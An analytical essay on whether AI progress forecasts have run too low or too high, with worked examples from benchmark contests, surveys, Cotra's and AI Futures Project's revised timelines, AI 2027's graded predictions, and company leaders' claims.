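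### Which record should an AI forecaster use?

Past forecasts about technology in general suggest caution about anything specific, and early AI forecasts suggest later dates. The records for computing, solar power and recent AI benchmarks all suggest that forecasts are too low. The answer therefore depends partly on the comparison class, the set of past forecasts used to judge a new one.

People who prefer the recent AI record argue that it is the only record about the same systems. Forecasters in 1965 had nothing to extend like METR's time horizon or decades of data on computing power, and many were giving opinions in passing. Holden Karnofsky makes this point about science-fiction writers and other futurists on the blog Cold Takes. He rates about half of Isaac Asimov's predictions as right and closer to 35% of Robert Heinlein's, and thinks it is in many ways unfair to compare such predictions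 with today's AI forecasts, which take far more work.

Others reply that a forecaster nearly always has some reason to call the present case special. The AI researchers of the 1960s had programs that proved theorems and played draughts, and they thought they were extending a trend too. Forecasts based on data can also fail. The programmer Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, gave Ray Kurzweil a score of 7%, although Kurzweil builds his forecasts on exponential trends in technology. Luu partly blames a habit of rounding facts up. Mullins found that extending measured trends was the most successful of the common methods, but she graded forecasts of the measured quantities themselves, whereas Kurzweil used the trends to predict what people would do with the technology.

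Repeated misses can also be a reason for a forecaster to trust her model less, rather than shift its output. If her detailed model of AI has been wrong five times, she might reasonably give more weight to how long hard technical goals have usually taken. She could then end up with a later date than if she had corrected for her past errors.

She can use more than one class, though. In the shrinkage formula, the wider class can supply her starting belief about her bias, which her recent errors then adjust. In the earlier example, five errors with a correlation of 0.35 justified a correction of 9.6 points, assuming she started out believing her bias was zero, give or take 10 points. The correction falls to about 7 points if she starts at −5 because of the early AI record, and rises to about 12 if she starts at +5 because of computing and solar power.

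The choice of comparison class matters at present because it shifts the correction by five points, which is large next to a correction of about ten. It would matter much less with a longer record, since with the equivalent of 20 independent errors the two starting points lead to corrections of 17.5 and 18.5 points.

She can also use the wider class to decide how much spread to allow around her starting belief. Albright found large differences between fields, and so did Kott and Perconti. If fields differ that much, the average over all technology is a weak guide to any one of them, so she should allow for a plausible bias of more than 10 points, which gives the recent record more weight. If she allows for 20 points, the same two starting beliefs give corrections of about 15 and 17 points.

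The choice may also depend on what she is forecasting. A score or cost with years of measurements resembles the solar and computing cases, where extending the trend was more accurate than expert opinion but still sometimes too low. The year in which AI will be able to do every job has no such measurements and is closer to the RAND list of 1964, where most of the predicted events had no recorded date half a century later.

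## What happened when forecasters corrected themselves?

Some recent AI forecasters made a large error, changed their forecasts and then had the new ones scored. Their results are a closer test than records from solar power or early AI, which cover other people's forecasts.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt paid professional forecasters on a platform called Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in a year later:

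| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The large error on MATH came from a single Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been about six points too high.

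Steinhardt himself had expected even less progress than the contestants. In July 2022 he made his own forecasts for the following June, and he explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He didn't add the old error to anything. For MATH he and his research group spent an hour estimating the next score in two ways:

- **From the trend.** The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85% by June 2023. Scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed down after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of that speed, which gave 71%.
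- **From the improvements still available.** Researchers could combine many attempted answers more cleverly, train on more mathematics or write better prompts. He found a gain of 14 points easy to imagine and 21 fairly plausible, which would mean a score between 64% and 71%.

He then raised his forecast slightly, towards the Metaculus median of 74%. For MMLU the same approach gave him about 83%. The actual scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

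| Forecaster, July 2022 | MATH | Signed error | MMLU | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | about 73% | −3 | about 83% | +3 |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | −4 | about 83% | +3 |
| Hypermind forecasters | 64.1% | +6 | 72.5% | +14 |

Everyone's earlier forecasts had been far too low, but Steinhardt and Metaculus now made only small errors, in opposite directions. Chance alone doesn't explain the improvement on MATH. The Hypermind forecasters' original 2021 estimate for June 2023 was 21%, so anyone who had kept it would have been 49 points too low, a bigger miss than the first.

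Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH, but their error on MMLU grew from 10 points to 14, and the result fell far outside their range for the second year running. Steinhardt had noticed in advance that two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, were strong on different subjects, and that a model combining their strengths would already have scored about 74% on MMLU, above Hypermind's median for a year later. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, thought Hypermind's forecasters were less well informed and that the site's display of current scores pulled their estimates down.

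The persuasion tournament ran during the same months, and some of its participants knew about the first miss. One cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Early in the tournament, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, largely because they hadn't accounted for Minerva. They later raised their forecasts a lot, but the final ones were still too low on both MATH and MMLU. The tournament's AI experts did better, and Steinhardt suspects that experts take more care over formal forecasts with a small reward than over the casual opinions he had heard before.

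His own success is weaker evidence than it seems. Both 2023 records came from GPT-4, so they amount to little more than one independent test. The direction of the MATH error also depended on the question's rule about training data. The paper that set the record included a method that improved the score by about another 10%, but that method used training data the question excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been above the Metaculus median instead of below it.

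The crowd did worse on its longer forecasts. In July 2022 its medians for MATH were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. According to Metaculus' *MATH SOTA in 2023-2025*, its last forecast for 2023 had a median of 76.3%, which was a little too high, but it later raised its median for a later date to 97.2%. A correction that is about right or slightly too large for a one-year forecast can still be too small for a three-year forecast.

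Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been correct. He estimated that the gain on MATH came mainly from a larger and better-trained model and from training it to write out solutions step by step. He had listed most of these sources, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model may have seen less specialised mathematics than the old record-holder, which would lower its score. These omissions partly cancelled out, but they might not in another year.

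### A survey of people who already expected fast progress

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had been surprised several times. Many of them answered the 2025 survey run by the website AI Digest, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. If people who have adjusted to fast progress tend to overshoot, the respondents' forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

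The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent expected. A value of 1 means the quantity grew as much as expected, and a value above 1 means it grew more.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
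| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The benchmark forecasts were a little low on average, but five errors from one year are too few to tell whether any bias remained. The two forecasts about wider effects were much less accurate, and missed in opposite directions. The RE-Bench forecast was nearly perfect, but it may also have been slightly low. The best recorded score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest models might have done better if tested.

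Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts for the coming year than the rest, but they weren't more accurate overall. Those who gave later dates did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the questions were independent, the chance of that was about one in nine, so the result is at most weak evidence that respondents underestimated the risks. Their reasons on the weapons question are more informative. Many correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but they didn't expect models to help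 people without expertise, which was also enough for a higher rating.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in that survey, but she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced o3's much higher score about a week after she answered. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She thought she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical usefulness. She hadn't recorded those earlier forecasts, so nobody can check whether she had overcorrected.

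In January 2026 she published new forecasts. Mechanically correcting for her 2025 errors would have lowered her benchmark forecasts, but she mostly extended current trends. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress seemed faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

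Less than two months later, in a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called that forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. But the model had solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time, and ten months remained in the year. Her new guess for December was over 100 hours. Lowering her January forecast to make up for the overestimates of 2025 would have made the error worse.

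Her new guess could prove too high. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, as METR's November 2026 update implies, a 4.8-hour horizon would reach about 48 hours by the end of December. That is twice her January forecast but less than half her March one. This calculation is rough, and the tests may not be able to measure horizons that long.

Her median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was an annual rate of $110 billion in December 2026, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #190*. That is an annual rate of $67 billion, so the other two companies would need a combined rate of only $43 billion to reach her median. These forecasts can't be given final scores until the end of the year.

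Cotra had also chosen ten tasks, five that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance. In August she scored them early on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Field | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
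| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a high-quality text game lasting ten hours | Not done |
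| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

AI systems had solved open research problems, but several people doubted that the systems could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra counted the task as beaten "in spirit". Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

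Simple counting gives weaker support for that figure. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year. With about 60% of the forecast period over, an even pace would have produced three. Three tasks were done or probably done, or four if the disputed mathematics paper counts, so progress was between exactly on pace and a third faster. Her larger figure also reflects how close she thought the remaining tasks were to completion.

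She didn't use it to raise her forecasts of the most extreme outcomes. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of a system better than the best human experts in every field. In August she wrote that she shouldn't necessarily increase these "mechanically", for two reasons. First, she had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes tasks easier for AI systems, and running a research programme is much harder to specify. Second, people whose views she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too high. If they were right about the extreme outcomes, some faster-than-expected progress would only justify the forecasts she had already made.

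The first reason is stronger because it identifies a difference between the resolved and unresolved questions. It is weaker for software, where the time-horizon result suggested faster progress on some skills that AI research needs. More direct evidence came three months later, when METR published an investigation of how much AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

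### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have kept a record of their median forecasts for the year AGI will arrive. The table draws on the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

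| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2021 Lifland moved his AGI forecasts later because he thought people interested in AI safety tended to expect AGI too soon, so his first date already included a correction. He then badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's contest, and in response he moved his median ten years earlier, to 2050, and gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Over the next three years he moved the median another 19 years earlier. If he had corrected fully in 2022, his later revisions should have been about as likely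 to move the date later as earlier, but all of them until April 2025 moved it earlier. This suggests that he adjusted too little, but doesn't prove it, because he also had new evidence during those years, including GPT-4.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later. An argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work persuaded Kokotajlo. Lifland found errors in the group's model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Real progress was also slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, at least on measurable quantities, where *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

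Then the dates moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Halstead.

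By November all the group's authors thought a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers, was likely to arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given an even chance of this before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance by then. The group's estimates of the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so at least one author's median was back to 2027 or earlier.

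METR thought that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Some people found the figure less shocking than the forecasters did. The same blogger pointed out that, six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one of its models. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who makes detailed forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

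### Has the bias gone?

The results differed between short-range benchmark forecasts and other forecasts. Forecasters who changed their method after 2022 stopped making very large errors on one-year benchmark questions, and their remaining errors went in both directions. Even the best possible forecaster would be too high in some years and too low in others, so alternating errors suggest overcorrection only if they are larger than the forecaster's stated uncertainty allows or if the forecaster could have predicted them.

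By that standard, Cotra's record doesn't clearly show a swing from overestimating to underestimating. Her overestimates in 2025 were mostly of benchmark scores, while her largest underestimate in 2026 was of a time horizon, and too few results have resolved to tell whether her bias changed or the measures simply differ. Her revenue forecast for 2025 was too low, and the one for 2026 may be too. Respondents to the 2025 survey also underestimated revenue, even though they had become more willing to expect fast progress on benchmarks and forecast those scores fairly well.

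The AI Futures dates are a better example of swings, since the same people moved the same kind of forecast several years later and then several years earlier within two years. No one knows yet which dates were wrong. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the 2025 move to later dates will look like an overcorrection for a scenario that was only modestly too fast. If it arrives in 2035, the 2026 move to earlier dates will look like an overreaction to one uncertain report. A median that moves by years in a few months shows that one piece of evidence can outweigh much of what the forecasters thought they knew, which is a reason for wide intervals more than for a shift in either direction.

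### Correcting twice

A reader who knows only that forecasters were too low in 2022 might still want to raise whatever they forecast next. Steinhardt's data show what would have happened. Suppose the reader had added the first year's error, 37.6 points on MATH and 10.4 on MMLU, to forecasts for June 2023:

| Forecast for June 2023 | Original | With the old error added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
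| Hypermind on MATH, made in 2021 | 21% | 59% | 69.6% |
| Hypermind on MATH, made in 2022 | 64.1% | 102% | 69.6% |
| Metaculus on MATH, made in 2022 | 74% | 112% | 69.6% |
| Hypermind on MMLU, made in 2022 | 72.5% | 83% | 86.4% |
| Metaculus on MMLU, made in 2022 | about 83% | 93% | 86.4% |

The correction greatly improves the 2021 forecast, because its forecasters hadn't yet seen the error. Adding it to the 2022 MATH forecasts gives impossible scores, because those forecasts started from the new record of 50% and already included the jump. On MMLU, it would have fixed Hypermind's forecast but made Metaculus's much worse. Forecasters on both platforms knew the same result but had adjusted to it by different amounts.

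A forecast can contain an earlier correction that isn't obvious. Forecasters who extend a recent trend automatically include past surprises, because those are part of the data. The question can also prompt an adjustment. In *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, Metaculus told forecasters that the 2022 result had been well outside the earlier prediction intervals. Adjustments can spread between forecasters, too. Steinhardt moved his MATH estimate towards a crowd that had seen the same miss, so averaging the two would count some of the same reaction twice.

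Published figures may include manual adjustments. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was about 1.5 years later than his group's model's, because he thought the model left out some obstacles. For AI better than top experts in every field, his median was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because he thought the model underestimated how quickly progress would speed up after the automated coder arrived. Anyone correcting the model for being too slow would need to know whether a figure was the model's output or Lifland's adjusted forecast.

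The safest approach is to count only errors in forecasts made since the last adjustment. For Steinhardt and Metaculus in mid-2023, that would have meant one small overestimate and one small underestimate, and so almost no correction. But when forecasters revise often, this approach leaves very little to count. The AI Futures authors have changed their forecasts at least three times in 2026, so their older errors come from views they no longer hold. Nearly all of their revised forecasts concern events that haven't happened yet.

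## Which forecasts since 2023 proved too fast?

AI Futures' predicted dates for AGI have not yet arrived, but its scenario *AI 2027* also made predictions for 2025 and 2026. Many of these proved too fast, and AI Futures published the grades itself. Several company leaders have also made predictions that did not come true by the dates they gave. In one experiment, programmers and outside experts badly overestimated how much AI tools would help.

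### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that starts in April 2025. In it, AI systems get steadily better at coding until early 2027, when they can do all of it. They then speed up AI research so much that, by about the end of 2027, one of them is far better than the best people at every mental task.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions by their pace multipliers, the actual speed divided by the predicted speed. Their overall figure was about 0.65, but the categories differed widely:

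| Measure | Scenario | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace | On pace or too fast |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Too fast |
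| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace | About right |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | Large and growing | 17% of the predicted pace | Far too fast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best system gained only 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario predicted, and respondents to the 2025 survey also overestimated progress on that benchmark. The scenario's time horizon forecast has two grades because its published graph contained an error and rose faster than the underlying model. Progress was on pace with the model but slower than the graph.

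The 17% figure needs the most care. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts that, after publishing the scenario, they decided AI tools had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI makes research 30% faster and expects it to make research 50% faster a year later, but the true figures turn out to be 10% and 30%. The speedup grew by 20 points, as she predicted, but her pace multiplier is zero because AI has only just reached the starting point she assumed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's error was mostly in overestimating how much AI was helping researchers in April 2025, and much less in predicting how fast that help would grow afterwards.

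The financial grades soon improved. Lifland wrote that by spring 2026 revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations were about on trend, close to the scenario's April forecast of $1 trillion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. It had said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that personal assistants would struggle to find users. It was less accurate about competition, placing the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals when the real gap was two months at most. Forecasters tend to be generous when they grade their own descriptive predictions, so these results deserve less weight than the numerical ones.

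### From a pace to a date

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The mean pace across all 15 is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gives 0.58 to 0.66. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the second method because they are less sure what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be. That is reasonable, but this method also gives more weight to the research speed-up, which they have to guess because they can't observe it directly.

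To turn a pace into a date, divide the scenario's waiting time by the multiplier. The scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, fills 2027. It therefore starts 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after. At a pace of 0.65 these become 32 and 51 months, which gives December 2027 and June 2029. The other averages give different dates:

| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
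|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average across categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average moves the start by 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years.

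The division assumes that the pace measured in the first year will hold for the rest of the scenario. This is doubtful for *AI 2027* in particular, because most of its dramatic events result from AI speeding up its own development, which had hardly begun in 2025.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase came from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Their biggest remaining error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, as respondents to the 2025 survey also had. Public interest is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, and leaving it out would have raised the pace further.

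They calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028. Both dates follow if the scenario reaches that stage about 20 months after publication, since 20 / 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is about 33.

### The authors' own expectations

A scenario that runs too fast is an overestimate only if its authors expected it to happen on time. *AI 2027* presented 2027 as its authors' most likely single year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that readers might treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains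 that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The scenario puts the middle of its takeoff 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and the middle of that year is 39 months after publication, which implies roughly 0.69 times the scenario's pace. Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2031, which implies about 0.36. The February result was 0.65, so the scenario was too fast, but Kokotajlo's forecast was about right and Lifland's was much too slow.

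Their model did have a flaw that pushed its dates earlier. In some of its runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by early 2029 whether it starts at 15 minutes or at one second. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a replacement released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

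### The November reversal

That correction now looks doubtful. The group brought its dates forward again in November 2026 because of a METR report on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up, the category with the worst grade in February, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

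The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the size of the change suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the pace was measured on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report. Progress looks slower on messier work. Naam found that from June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the scenario implies.

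For 2025, *AI 2027* was too fast on most of what its authors measured, but by months, not years. Its claims about 2027 can't be checked yet. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took the later dates its authors gave in November 2025 as proof that AGI would not come in Donald Trump's second term. That was premature, since the term lasts until January 2029.

### Predictions by company leaders

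In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within "three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

The first deadline passed in September 2025. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that autumn, Ryan Greenblatt judged that the prediction had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept, but employees there estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. Anthropic later said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Amodei's figure was therefore about a year late for his own company and further off for the world's code. Nobody can call the second half of his prediction wrong, because he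 said only that it "may" happen.

His company, Anthropic, also made the most specific prediction of very advanced AI. In a March 2025 post about its advice to the White House, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Greenblatt noticed that the advice itself said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We expect" sounds like a chance above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. The Amodei essay that the post cites was weaker still, since it allowed that powerful AI could take much longer.

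Greenblatt argued that powerful AI should at least be able to carry out AI research with almost no human help, so the prediction will have failed if no system can do this by the start of July 2027. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

To see what Anthropic's date of March 2027 required, he compressed the timeline of *AI 2027*, which reaches powerful AI in September 2027. In October 2025 he thought real systems were about four months behind the story, so the industry had to cover about 27 months of it in 17, moving roughly 1.6 times as fast as the story does. On that schedule, research engineers would need to work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AI would have to do all of their work by December.

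He gave several reasons to doubt it:

- METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, far short of full automation.
- Real tasks inside companies are messier than METR's tests, and METR compares AI systems with good engineers, not the best ones.
- The last few skills that AI lacks may take a long time to add.
- Making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because research also needs computing power.

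The best counterargument he had heard was that AI could barely do software tasks on its own a year and a half earlier, so another year and a half might be enough.

By December 2026 the prediction was probably wrong, but this was not yet certain. In November METR found human researchers still in control of Anthropic's work, so AI had not taken over research engineering on the schedule Greenblatt set out. However, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is a doubling of the normal speed of progress, which is far short of replacing the researchers.

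Greenblatt's own forecasts were too slow on some steps. The trend he used implied an 80% time horizon of about three hours at the end of 2026, a level Anthropic's Mythos preview had already reached in May. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he sharply raised his expectations for large software tasks whose results are easy to check. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on such tasks, even those that would take a person years.

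Elon Musk's predictions are easier to judge, although he gave no test for them. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". On any ordinary reading, neither prediction had come true by the end of 2025. Anyone who had followed the first had good reason to discount the second.

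Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more hedged forecast in January 2025, writing that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce. His forecast is too vague to score, but the popular slogan that 2025 would be "the year of agents" was right for programmers and too early for almost everyone else. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July, could book a trip but did not catch on widely, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Coding agents did catch on, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September, after its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

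He also said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which has more than two years left. His prediction that systems able to reach new insights would appear in 2026 was fairly accurate, since AI systems had solved open research problems by August.

### METR's trial of coding tools

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools helped people, whereas tests of AI usually measure what a system can do alone. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

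| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the trial | 24% less |
| Experts in economics | 39% less |
| Experts in machine learning | 38% less |
| Programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, although the programmers had expected 76. The 95% interval for the increase was 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been small, but a large speed-up is very unlikely. These forecasts were wrong for these people and tools, but they may have been less wrong for beginners or for programmers working on unfamiliar code, who have more to gain from help.

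METR ran a larger study from August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought these figures were too low, because some programmers declined to join or held back certain tasks to avoid working without AI. The speed-up of nearly 40% that experts forecast may therefore have arrived late, but the study doesn't establish when.

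The trial also weakens evidence from people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. After finishing the work, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by a fifth, although the work had taken a fifth longer with it. In METR's informal polls at Anthropic, employees with the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may well be much faster, but people judge this poorly, and the programmers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped.

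### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

For much of 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when a "weakly general" AI system would first be publicly known was around 2027. In late July 2026, it was August 2028. The expected wait was still about two years, although a year had passed.

This forecast seems to be proving too fast, but its criteria make that hard to judge. A single system must pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by text. It must also score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Several of these tasks were easy for AI systems by 2026, but companies had little reason to build one system that did all four, or to submit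 it to the required tests. The Turing test requirement is modeled on the Loebner Prize, a contest that has not run since 2019.

A forecaster could therefore move her date later because AI was improving more slowly, or because she had realised that nobody was trying to meet the question's criteria. The second explanation fits better with the platform's harder question about general AI, whose median moved slightly earlier during 2026, from about 2033 to October 2032. Unless the crowd thought AI was getting closer to the harder goal and further from the easier one, the criteria explain much of the difference between the two shifts. Neither question has resolved, so neither date has been shown to be wrong.

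### Did the same people underestimate AI before?

The forecasts that proved too fast mostly did not come from the people whose earlier forecasts were too low. Musk and Amodei were not among the surveyed researchers and superforecasters who missed the benchmark results of 2022, and company heads expected much faster progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did. Kokotajlo's dates were early throughout, and the largest known case of progress outpacing his expectations came only in November 2026.

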